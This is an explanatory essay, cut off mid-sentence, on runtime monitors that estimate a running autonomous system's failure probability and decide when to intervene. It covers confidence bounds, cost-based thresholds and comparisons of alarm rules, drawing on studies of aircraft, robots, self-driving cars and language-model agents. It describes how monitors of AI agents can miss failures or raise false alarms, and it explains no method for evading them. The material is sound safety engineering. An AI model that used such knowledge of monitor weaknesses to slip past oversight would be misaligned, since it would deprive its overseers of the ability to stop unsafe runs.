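# Confidence bounds and intervention thresholds for running autonomous systems

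## What does it mean to intervene on an estimated probability of failure?

Runtime monitoring means watching an autonomous system while it operates in order to step in before it fails. The monitor is a separate program that follows one run of the system at a time, such as a flight, a delivery or a coding task. It estimates the probability that the run will fail and raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold. The alarm triggers an intervention, which may be a stop, a reset, a handover to a person or a switch to a safer controller. Engineers have built such monitors for aircraft, cars, satellites and robots, and lately for software agents that run on language models.

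### From a camera reading to a go-around

An autonomous plane is on its final approach, and a maintenance vehicle may be about to cross the runway. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) introduced this case, and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) returned to it. Failure means that the plane comes closer to ground traffic than a safety rule allows. The plane can land or go around, which means breaking off the approach, climbing to a safe altitude, repositioning and trying again.

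The monitor never sees the vehicle's true position, only noisy camera readings, so it works from the whole sequence of them. In the model that Junges and colleagues use, the vehicle has three possible positions and the plane three distance zones, and a description of the sensor gives the chance of each reading in each situation. Bayes' rule turns the readings so far into a probability for every situation the plane might really be in. Each situation carries its own risk, for instance the probability of a collision within the next so many steps. The failure probability is the average of those risks, weighted by how likely each situation is:

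failure probability = sum over situations of P(situation, given the readings) × risk in that situation

Suppose, for example, that the readings leave a 90% probability that the vehicle is standing clear, with a 0.5% risk of failure; a 7% probability that it has begun to move, with a 10% risk; and a 3% probability that it is already on the runway, with a 60% risk. The overall risk is 0.45% + 0.7% + 1.8%, or about 3%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the vehicle is already on the runway, even though this has only a 3% probability.

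The monitor then compares the 3% with its threshold. If the threshold is lower, the alarm goes off and the plane goes around. Otherwise the approach continues and the calculation starts again with the next reading. Nobody can put a sensible probability on what the vehicle's driver will choose to do, so Junges and colleagues' monitor takes the highest risk that any behaviour of the vehicle could produce and compares that with the threshold.

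A monitor without a model of the world can learn to estimate the probability of failure from recorded runs. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does this for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program trained by trial and error to collect reward. It labels each run safe or unsafe and trains a classifier on the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's predictions of how much reward each available action will bring. At every time step, the classifier gives a new probability that the run will turn unsafe, and the rest of the loop is the same as in the runway example.

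Either way, the output is an estimate, which can come with a confidence interval. The interval's upper bound is calculated to lie at or above the true probability in a stated share of repetitions of the estimation, such as 95%, and its lower bound to lie at or below the true probability in a stated share.

### Right alarms, false alarms and the base rate

A run has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it would have failed without help and whether the monitor raised an alarm. The table shows the number of runs with each outcome when 20 of 1,000 runs would fail without help and the monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly stops 5% of the successes.

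| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 right alarms | 49 false alarms |
| No alarm | 2 missed failures | 931 runs correctly left alone |
| All runs | 20 | 980 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that fail when nobody intervenes, here 2%. The detection rate is the share of failing runs in which the alarm goes off before the run ends, here 18 of 20. The false-alarm rate is the share of alarms among runs that would have succeeded without intervention, here 49 of 980. Lead time, which is not in the table, is the time between the alarm and the failure.

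There are 67 alarms in all, and 18 of them are right, about 27%. This surprises people who hear "90% detection, 5% false alarms" and expect an alarm to be nearly always right. The explanation is that successes outnumber failures 49 to 1, so a small share of the successes is still a large number of runs. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works with the same four outcomes for storm and frost warnings. With base rate s, detection rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share of right alarms is

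sH / (sH + (1 − s)F)

This expression depends heavily on the base rate. If the same monitor watches a system that fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, it gives 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% are correct. If the system fails in 2 of 1,000 runs, fewer than 4% are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the original 2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% without reducing the detection rate.

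Figuet (2023) counted between 1.5 and 6 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches at large European airports. A landing monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would trigger roughly 50 unnecessary go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, at least eight times the present number.

These definitions depend on what would have happened without an intervention, but once the plane has gone around, nobody can observe whether the landing would have been safe. An operator can measure the rates by recording alarms without acting on them, or by simulation. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured them for robot arms in a simulator. One of its monitors counts how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks. On one robot policy, the base rate was 13.7%, the detection rate 87.9% and the false-alarm rate 7.25%. The average alarm in a failing run came at step 133 of 220,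 a lead time of 87 steps. The three rates imply that about two in three alarms were correct.

### Where the threshold comes from

Whether 27% or 66% right is good enough depends on what the alarms set in motion. Let an intervention cost C, let a failure cost L, and let the intervention prevent a coming failure with probability e. Suppose the monitor puts the failure probability at p. Letting the run continue has an expected cost of pL. Intervening costs C for certain, plus the failures that happen anyway, (1 − e)pL. Intervening is cheaper when

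C + (1 − e)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

With C = 1, L = 50 and e = 0.8 the threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. The plane at 3% is just above it: continuing has an expected cost of 1.5, and going around costs 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3. At 2% the order flips, 1.0 against 1.2. (A real collision costs far more than fifty go-arounds, so a real landing threshold calculated this way would be much lower. The figures would better suit a warehouse robot.)

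The threshold depends on e as well as on C and L. With the same C and L, an intervention that works one time in five is worthwhile only once the probability of failure reaches 10%, and one that works less than one time in fifty is never worthwhile. Since a late intervention usually works less often than an early one, the right threshold can rise as a run goes on. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an aircraft or vehicle with a defect would take longer to return to base than to finish the mission, so aborting may be pointless.

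Weather forecasters have used the special case e = 1 since the early twentieth century. In this case, the rule is to act when the probability exceeds C/L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects values of that ratio from studies of actual decisions, all far below one half: 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives the threshold for any table of four costs, and gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

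Yet many monitors use a threshold of 50%. It is the default for two-class prediction in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls such fixed rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example in which the tuned threshold is about 2%. Zolfagharian and colleagues also use 50%, and apply it in turn to the estimate, the upper bound and the lower bound.

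A threshold of one half implies that C/(eL) = 1/2. If the intervention is perfectly effective, this means that a failure costs only twice as much as an intervention. If e = 0.8, it means two and a half times as much. An operator with e = 0.8 whose failures cost fifty times as much as an intervention, and who keeps the default, will let a run continue at a failure probability of 40%. Continuing then has an expected cost of 20 times that of an intervention, while intervening would have an expected cost of 5 times, including the remaining risk of failure. I can think of few safety-critical systems in which a failure is only two or three times as bad as a precautionary stop.

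Acting on all of a monitor's alarms lowers the expected total cost when the share of correct alarms exceeds the same ratio, C/(eL). In the example with 1,000 runs, never intervening costs 20 × 50 = 1,000, and intervening in every run costs 1,200. Acting on all 67 alarms costs 67 and prevents 14.4 failures on average, which leaves 5.6 failures and a total cost of 347. Acting on the alarms therefore removes about two thirds of the cost of never intervening, even though nearly three in four alarms are wrong. If L were 2.5 instead, the threshold would be 50%, and acting on the same alarms would raise the total from 50 to 81.

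For the robot arms, by contrast, acting on the monitor's alarms was worse than never intervening. Two-thirds of the alarms were correct, but every failure in the simulator was a timeout, so stopping a failing attempt early saved only its remaining steps, while a needless reset threw away an attempt that was about to succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that intervening would be worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate were about 1% or lower, and the monitor's rate was 7%.

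All of this assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 3% of runs given a 3% probability of failure do fail. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that p only has to be accurate at the threshold, as long as riskier cases fall above it and safer ones below. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits models whose decisions either take effect automatically or go to review. If a wrong automatic action counts as much as ten reviews, the formula gives a threshold of 10% probability of error. With that threshold, one calibrated model had a loss of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to data. A poorly calibrated model had a loss of 0.99, which a standard correction of its probabilities reduced to 0.79.

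### What the threshold leaves open

Even a well-calibrated monitor gives only a rough estimate of p. If the evidence behind the plane's 3% is compatible with anything from 1% to 8%, then at a threshold of 2.5% an alarm tied to the upper bound goes off and one tied to the lower bound does not. The errors can also be lopsided. In a test where one robot tracks another, Skurka and colleagues compared learned monitors with an ideal one that uses the system's true probabilities. A monitor that used a single learned estimate for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases. Most of the errors were small, but some were large in a test built around rarely visited situations, where a monitor has the least data.

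The derivation also assumes that the decision is made only once. A landing monitor that checks every second for two minutes has 120 chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 11% of safe landings would end in a go-around. Successive readings are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 0.1%. The formula also compares intervening now with never intervening. With repeated checks, the plane at 3% can often wait a second for a better estimate and go around then, if going around will still work.

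The formula also treats intervention as a fixed cost, but intervening can itself cause harm. Failure to go around is the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, and crews follow the go-around policy in only about 3% of unstable approaches. But go-arounds have also ended in disaster. FlightGlobal reported from an industry forum that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Interrupting a software agent can also make it more likely to fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points when its alarms could interrupt the agent's work.

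## How can a failure probability be bounded from above and below?

"Probability of failure" can refer to two quantities. One is the failure rate, the share of runs that fail over many runs of the same system. The other is the failure probability of the current run, given what the monitor has observed so far. A delivery robot with a 2% failure rate may currently have a 40% failure probability because one of its wheels is slipping.

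An operator can bound a system's failure rate by running it many times and counting the failures. The current run happens only once, so bounding its failure probability requires a model that connects it to earlier runs, and the bound is only as reliable as that model.

### Counting failures over many runs

Suppose that a system fails in 3 of 100 test runs. The estimated failure rate is 3%, but a true rate of 2% or 5% could easily have produced the same count. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also known as the exact binomial interval, contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. Its two ends solve

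P(3 or fewer failures in 100 runs, if the rate is the upper bound) = 2.5%

P(3 or more failures in 100 runs, if the rate is the lower bound) = 2.5%

The solution is an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, whatever it is, in at least 95% of repetitions of the test. The simpler textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.3% to 6.3% for the same data. A negative failure rate is impossible, and when there are no failures the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the system were certain never to fail.

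If a system has no failures in n runs, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of n successes in a row. The solution is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 300 runs therefore give an upper bound of about 1%. This bound is one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% risk of error is the risk that the true rate is higher. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 runs.

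Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed average of n independent runs lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average. For 100 runs and δ = 5% the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so 3 failures in 100 give an interval from 0 to 16.6%, about twice as wide as the exact one. For small rates the difference is larger: the one-sided version puts the upper bound for 300 runs without a failure at 7.1%. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful, because it holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that a robot completes, and because the margin depends only on n. An operator can calculate before any testing that a margin of 10 points takes 185 runs and a margin of 1 point about 18,400.

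A monitor's error rates also need upper and lower bounds. If an operator had measured the earlier example's detection rate of 18 in 20 and false-alarm rate of 49 in 980, the exact intervals would be 68% to 99% for detection and 3.7% to 6.6% for false alarms. The detection rate is much less certain because it is estimated from only the 20 failing runs.

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that the operator chose the number of runs in advance. If the operator recalculates the interval after every run and stops when it looks good, the guarantee no longer holds unless the bounds are designed for repeated checks.

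### The limits of mileage evidence

For very rare failures, the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through the case of self-driving cars, using figures from a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its maker needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles of driving without a death.

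Waymo, the largest developer at the time, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020. Twenty million miles without a death give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Showing that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Large fleets can eventually drive such distances, but a company that wants to show its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs a hundred times as many miles, or 27.5 billion without a death.

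These figures also assume that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. But manufacturers change the software and move the cars to new cities during testing, so many of the accumulated miles were driven with an older version. Less strict limits take far fewer miles to demonstrate. For a farm vehicle that has to fail less than once in 1,000 miles, 3,000 miles without a failure are enough.

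### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian calculation treats the unknown failure rate as a quantity with a probability distribution. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the assessor believes before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual choice for a rate is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act like a failures and b successes seen beforehand. After k failures in n runs the distribution becomes

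Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

and its 2.5% and 97.5% points are the lower and upper bounds. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an assessor with little to go on, sets a and b to one half. For 3 failures in 100 runs it gives an interval from 0.9% to 7.8%, slightly narrower than the exact one.

A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the rate, given the prior and the data. Most people want the Bayesian statement, but it depends on the prior.

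The choice of prior has little effect when there are many failures but a large effect when there are none. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a fleet has 43 deaths and has to show a rate 20% below that of human drivers. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, it needs 6.40 billion miles, and with the Jeffreys prior it needs 6.33 billion. With no deaths and the human rate as the target, the uniform prior gives 275 million miles, the same as in the classical calculation, but the Jeffreys prior gives only about 176 million. The choice of prior, which many assessors make for mathematical convenience, therefore changes the required testing by nearly 100 million miles.

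Zhao and colleagues propose to ask the assessor for less. Instead of a full distribution, the assessor states a single probability θ that the car already meets its engineering goal, a rate ε. Among all priors that agree with this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a record without deaths, this worst prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the company wants to rule out. Each safe mile makes the bad possibility slightly less likely relative to the good one. The odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, after about

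n = ln( 19(1 − θ)/θ ) / (p − ε)

miles. If p is the human rate and ε a hundredth of it, an assessor who starts with θ = 90% needs 69 million miles and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million. The formula also shows how much work the prior does, because an assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles at all. The evidence for θ therefore has to be good. It might come from verifying a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop without machine learning.

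Deaths greatly increase the mileage needed to support such a claim. In the example with 43 deaths, the assessor who started 90% confident in the goal would need 79 billion miles. Doubts about a software update also increase the mileage. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no less safe, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than if the assessor had evaluated it from scratch with the original 90% confidence in the goal.

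### The spread of an ensemble

For a single run, the easiest bound to calculate comes from a monitor made up of many models. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. Every tree trains on its own random resample of the recorded runs, in which some runs appear several times and others not at all. Zolfagharian and colleagues use a forest whose trees each classify the current run as safe or unsafe, and take the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the failure probability. Their bounds are

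mean ± 1.96 × σ/√m

where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' outputs and m is the number of trees.

This interval is flawed because an operator who adds trees to improve the monitor can silence an alarm, even though the run, the training data and the estimate have not changed. Suppose that 45% of the trees classify the run as unsafe and that the alarm sounds when the upper bound reaches 50%. For yes-or-no outputs with a mean of 45%, σ is 0.497. The upper bound is 54.8% with 100 trees, which triggers the alarm, but only 48.1% with 1,000 trees, which does not. The alarm stops sounding at about 380 trees. The same change raises the lower bound from 35.2% to 41.9%, which would trigger an alarm that requires the lower bound to reach 40%.

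The interval describes how far the average of m trees may lie from the average of infinitely many trees grown from the same recorded runs. It is a reasonable answer to that question, which is of little interest to an operator. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the interval in one place as a range for the forest's prediction and in another as a range for the actual probability of a violation, and only the first description is right. (Their formula for the two bounds also leaves out the factor 1.96. Without it, 100 trees give an upper bound of 49.97%, just too low for an alarm.)

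Limited data causes the more important error. Each of the three forests in that study was trained on between 215 and 279 unsafe runs, and a different sample of runs would have produced a different forest. Because all the trees in a forest draw on the same records, they would have shifted together, so averaging over more trees cannot remove this error.

Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, show how to estimate this error from the trees that already exist. Let N be the number of copies of one particular recorded run in a tree's resample, and let t be that tree's output for the current run. If trees with more copies of the recorded run tend to give higher outputs, the forecast depends on that record, and a new set of records would change it. The method, called the infinitesimal jackknife, measures this dependence for every record and adds up the squares:

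variance from limited data ≈ sum over recorded runs of [covariance of N and t]²

The ordinary jackknife does something similar by comparing the whole forest with the trees whose resamples leave out a given record. In theory and simulations, the ordinary version tends to overestimate the variance and the infinitesimal one tends to underestimate it, so Wager and colleagues suggest averaging the two when data are scarce.

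With too few trees, chance differences between the trees look like dependence on the records and inflate both estimates. For the infinitesimal version, the correction is to subtract n × σ²/m, where n is the number of recorded runs. With 2,200 recorded runs and 1,000 trees at a mean of 45%, this comes to 0.54. A quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25, so the uncorrected figure would be useless. Even with the correction, the number of trees has to grow in proportion to the number of recorded runs. If the corrected standard error settles at 6 percentage points as trees are added, the upper bound settles near 57%, and additional trees only make that figure more precise.

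### Why the probabilities must also be calibrated

The jackknife interval shows how much the forest's output would vary with new training data, but a stable output can still be wrong. Wager and colleagues trained forests to recognise spam from 57 features of an email. In one forest, each tree could choose from only five randomly picked features at every split. Its outputs had small standard errors, almost all below 0.1, but its probabilities were too moderate. Where it gave an email a probability of around 0.8 of being spam, a forest with 19 features to choose from made the same classification with a more extreme probability. The researchers suspected that more data would not have corrected this. A monitor with the same fault would give an inaccurate failure probability with a narrow interval around it.

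Recorded runs that played no part in the training can reveal such errors. Suppose that 100 of them had a score of about 45% at some point, and that 62 of these went on to fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 62 in 100 is 52% to 72%. An alarm at 50% should then go off even if it follows the lower bound, although the forest's estimate is below the threshold. (Each run should count only once, because all the readings from one run share the same outcome.)

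This check bounds the failure rate by counting failures among runs the monitor can't distinguish. For practical purposes, that rate is what the current run's failure probability means. The check needs enough recorded runs near the threshold, and those runs have to resemble the ones the monitor will watch. The jackknife is still useful for finding runs unlike the training data, where a correction that holds on average may fail.

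### A Markov chain learned from logs

Another approach is to model how runs unfold. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that use a language model to choose each action. One example is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A domain expert picks a few yes-or-no facts, in this case whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state.

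The program then counts in the logs how often one state follows another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 steps from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so that transition has a probability of 16.8%. The program also adds one imaginary observation to every transition that is physically possible, so that an event missing from the logs does not get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The failure probability of each state follows from the equation

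failure probability of a state = sum over next states of P(next state) × failure probability of the next state

with a value of 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for a safe end. Suppose, for example, that an agent has left the stove on, and that at each step it has a 70% chance of going back and finishing safely, a 25% chance of staying away and a 5% chance of running out of time. Then f = 0.05 + 0.25f, which gives a failure probability f of 6.7%.

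Wang and colleagues state their threshold as a minimum probability of staying safe. A setting of 0.9 means that the alarm goes off when the failure probability exceeds 10%. In tests with simulated household tasks, the monitor either stopped the agent on an alarm or added a warning to its instructions:

| Response to an alarm | Alarm above a failure probability of | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
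|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also cut completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 82%. A rough check using the table suggests that the chain overestimates the risk. With the threshold at 70%, stopping removed 11.5 percentage points of unsafe runs and 10.4 points of successful ones, so only about half of the stopped runs would have failed. If the probabilities were calibrated, at least 70% should have.

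The driving tests gave similar results. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor warned before every failure. With the threshold at a 70% failure probability, it raised no false alarms, and the longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of those only a hundredth of a second. With the threshold at 50%, the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of safe drives, and at 30% in all of them. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain. The training scenarios may also have contributed, since they came from a tool that generates traffic violations.

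The number of recorded runs determines how far the chain's estimate can be from the truth. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality also gives the lower figure. They used 30 runs per scenario, to see whether the monitor would be useful with little data. For a share counted directly in 30 runs, Hoeffding's 95% margin is 25 points.

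Even the 10-point guarantee would be too loose for many thresholds. An upper bound equal to the estimate plus 10 points can never be below 10%, so an alarm set to sound when the upper bound reaches 10% would sound constantly. The guarantee also assumes that the list of states is adequate. If the expert leaves out a fact that matters, such as how long the agent has already been away, the chain treats two very different situations as the same state, and collecting more logs will not correct the error.

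### Combining confidence in separate assumptions

Formal verification can prove that a controller will keep a vehicle safe for every starting point and every disturbance within stated limits. The proof applies only while its assumptions hold, so *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes monitoring them.

One test system is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. The proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading lie in a certain region and that it moves as its equations predict. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of the two probabilities, so 95% and 90% give 85.5%.

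Since the vehicle is safe whenever both assumptions hold, its failure probability is at most 100% − 85.5% = 14.5%. The lower bound depends on how often the vehicle stays safe despite a broken assumption. In the experiments, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6% of such cases, so the lower bound would be roughly 0.94 × 14.5%, or 13.6%. For the other test system, a small car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, the figure was 18%, and the same calculation gives 11.9%. If the proof had made stricter assumptions than the system needs, broken assumptions would often be harmless and the two bounds would be far apart.

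Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both assumptions hold only if the assumptions are independent. They might not be, since a strong current could both push the vehicle out of its region and make its equations wrong. However the assumptions are related, the probability that both hold is at least 95% + 90% − 100% = 85%, which is close to the product of 85.5%. The gap is larger with probabilities of 70% and 60%, where the product is 42% but the guaranteed minimum is 30%.

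The upper bound on the failure probability also loosens because a product of 85.5% can come from many pairs of confidences, and the proof by Ruchkin and colleagues has to cover all of them. Under their independence conditions and with perfectly calibrated monitors, the proof guarantees only that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least the square of the product, here 73%. The proven upper bound is then 27% instead of 14.5%, and it rises to 35% if either monitor can be off by up to 5 points. A weighted average of the two confidences is worse than the product because it can remain high when one assumption has almost certainly failed. With equal weights, confidences of 95% and 10% average to 52.5%, while their product is 9.5%.

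The experiments covered 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle, some with a stuck fin. Ruchkin and colleagues compared monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the car, the individual monitors reached 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences reached 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the individual monitors reached 0.80 and 0.66, and the product reached 0.82. Another method reached 0.92 on the underwater vehicle, but it has to learn from data from both monitors on the same runs.

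Ruchkin and colleagues first calibrated each monitor with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits two parameters to recorded outcomes. They also tried a version that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. They then measured the largest amount by which the stated confidence in safety exceeded the observed frequency of safety. For the underwater vehicle, this fell from 18 percentage points to −8, so the product had become cautious at every level of confidence. For the car, it stayed at about 18 points. One of the car's two monitors had become more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was at least 90%, the range where overstating safety is most likely to prevent an alarm.

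## Should the alarm follow the upper bound, the estimate or the lower bound?

A monitor that gives an interval as well as an estimate can raise the alarm when the upper bound reaches the threshold, when the estimate does, or only when the lower bound does. If θ is the threshold, p the estimate and w the distance from the estimate to each bound, the rules are

upper-bound rule: alarm when p + w ≥ θ, which means p ≥ θ − w

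estimate rule: alarm when p ≥ θ

lower-bound rule: alarm when p − w ≥ θ, which means p ≥ θ + w

Setting the alarm by a confidence bound is equivalent to setting it by the estimate with a threshold that depends on the width of the interval. On any single run, the upper-bound rule raises the alarm no later than the estimate rule, and the estimate rule no later than the lower-bound rule. The upper-bound rule therefore catches at least as many failures as the other two, but it also raises at least as many false alarms.

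If the interval always had the same width, the operator could get the same alarms by using the estimate and changing θ. The bounds add information only when two situations have the same estimate but intervals of different widths. Suppose a delivery robot failed in 2 of 10 earlier runs on gravel and 20 of 100 on wet pavement. Both estimates are 20%, but the exact 95% interval is 3% to 56% for gravel and 13% to 29% for wet pavement. An upper-bound rule with a threshold of 40% raises the alarm only on gravel, while a lower-bound rule with a threshold of 10% raises it only on wet pavement. For the same estimate, having fewer records makes an alarm more likely under the upper-bound rule and less likely under the lower-bound rule.

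### A comparison on three simulated tasks

In the SMARLA study, Zolfagharian and colleagues made an early direct comparison of alarms that follow the upper bound, the estimate and the lower bound. Their monitor sorts each of the agent's Q-values into a bucket of fixed size and treats all situations whose Q-values fall into the same buckets as one abstract state. In one task, this reduced about 425,000 situations to 1,659 abstract states. The monitor's random forest receives one yes-or-no entry per abstract state, which records whether the run has visited that state so far, but it receives no information about the order of the visits.

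In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a run fails if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and a run fails if the car crosses the left edge of the track. In Highway, the agent drives on a three-lane road for up to 30 steps, and a run fails if it hits another vehicle. The researchers ran each agent 1,000 times and recorded when each rule, with θ at 50%, would first have raised the alarm.

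| Task | Rule | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left before the failure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | Upper bound | 21 | 74 | 2 |
| | Estimate | 33 | 63 | 1 |
| | Lower bound | 44 | 51 | 1 |
| Cart-Pole | Upper bound | 41 | 105 | 11 |
| | Estimate | 49 | 96 | 2 |
| | Lower bound | 57 | 83 | 0 |
| Highway | Upper bound | 4.0 | 3.1 | 46 |
| | Estimate | 4.2 | 2.9 | 40 |
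| | Lower bound | 3.6 | 3.0 | 38 |

With the upper-bound rule, the monitor predicted all 132 failures in Mountain-Car and all 99 in Cart-Pole. This rule gave 23 more steps of warning than the lower-bound rule in Mountain-Car, with one extra false alarm, and 21 more in Cart-Pole, with 11 extra false alarms among 901 safe runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues conclude that the upper bound is the best choice, which is reasonable for these two tasks if the extra warning is useful.

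On the Highway task, however, the monitor predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms were right. The reported precision is still about 96%, because it averages the precision of "unsafe" and "safe" verdicts and gives the "safe" verdicts 94% of the weight. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also be correct on 94% of the runs.

The scores also seem to leave out some of the false alarms. At step 15, the weighted recall, which equals the share of all runs with a correct verdict, was 97%. That means about 30 verdicts were wrong, but the 19 missed collisions and 46 false alarms add up to 65. The scores probably include only the verdicts that stand at a given step. An alarm that sounded at step 3 and had stopped by step 15 would then not count as false at step 15, although an operator would have stopped the car at step 3.

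On Highway, the lower-bound rule has an earlier average alarm time than the upper-bound rule, even though it cannot raise an alarm earlier on any single run. The averages cover only the failures each rule detected, and the lower-bound rule probably missed some that the upper-bound rule caught late, which would lower its average. The latest detection came at step 10 with the lower bound and at step 15 with the upper bound.

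The researchers also tried a second version of the Highway monitor, which counts how often the run has visited each abstract state. At the end of the run, the warning times were in the expected order, with 4.0 steps before the collision for the upper bound, 3.6 for the estimate and 2.9 for the lower bound. The false alarms numbered 67, 51 and 39, respectively. Compared with the lower bound, the upper bound therefore gave 1.1 more steps of warning but 28 more false alarms.

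A more basic problem is that the width of these intervals adds almost no information to the estimate. The intervals cover only the error from having a limited number of trees (see the previous section). When every tree gives a yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation of the verdicts is √(p(1 − p)), so the width depends only on the estimate and the number of trees. With 100 trees, the upper bound reaches 50% when the estimate reaches 40.4%, and the lower bound reaches 50% when the estimate reaches 59.6%. The three rules therefore amount to three fixed thresholds on the estimate, at about 40%, 50% and 60%. If the trees give graded probabilities, the rules match fixed thresholds only approximately.

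Zolfagharian and colleagues also varied θ, using 25%, 50% and 75% with each rule. In all three tasks, a lower θ brought earlier alarms but more false ones, and a higher θ brought later alarms and more missed failures. They consider 50% a balanced choice but advise operators to test several values on their own system. For a forest of 100 yes-or-no trees, the nine combinations of rule and θ are equivalent to nine thresholds on the estimate, from about 18% to about 82%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of moving the threshold, but it can't show whether a monitor should treat poorly known situations differently from well-known ones, because situations with the same estimate get the same interval.

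The researchers let every run continue to its end without acting on the alarms, so they know how many steps were left after each alarm but not whether those steps would have been enough to prevent the failure.

### Why a single decision depends only on the mean

There is a strong argument that neither bound should matter. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, considers a decision-maker who is unsure what probability to assign to an event such as the failure of a nuclear plant. Howard imagines a definitive number, which the decision-maker would adopt as the probability if they learned it. Decisions that must be made without further information should then use the mean of that number's possible values.

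Take the warehouse robot from the first section, where an intervention costs 1, a failure costs 50 and the intervention prevents 80% of failures, so that the threshold is 2.5%. Suppose that the robot is in one of two situations that its monitor can't distinguish. There is a 75% chance that the failure probability is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 9%. The mean is 3%. Continuing has an expected cost of

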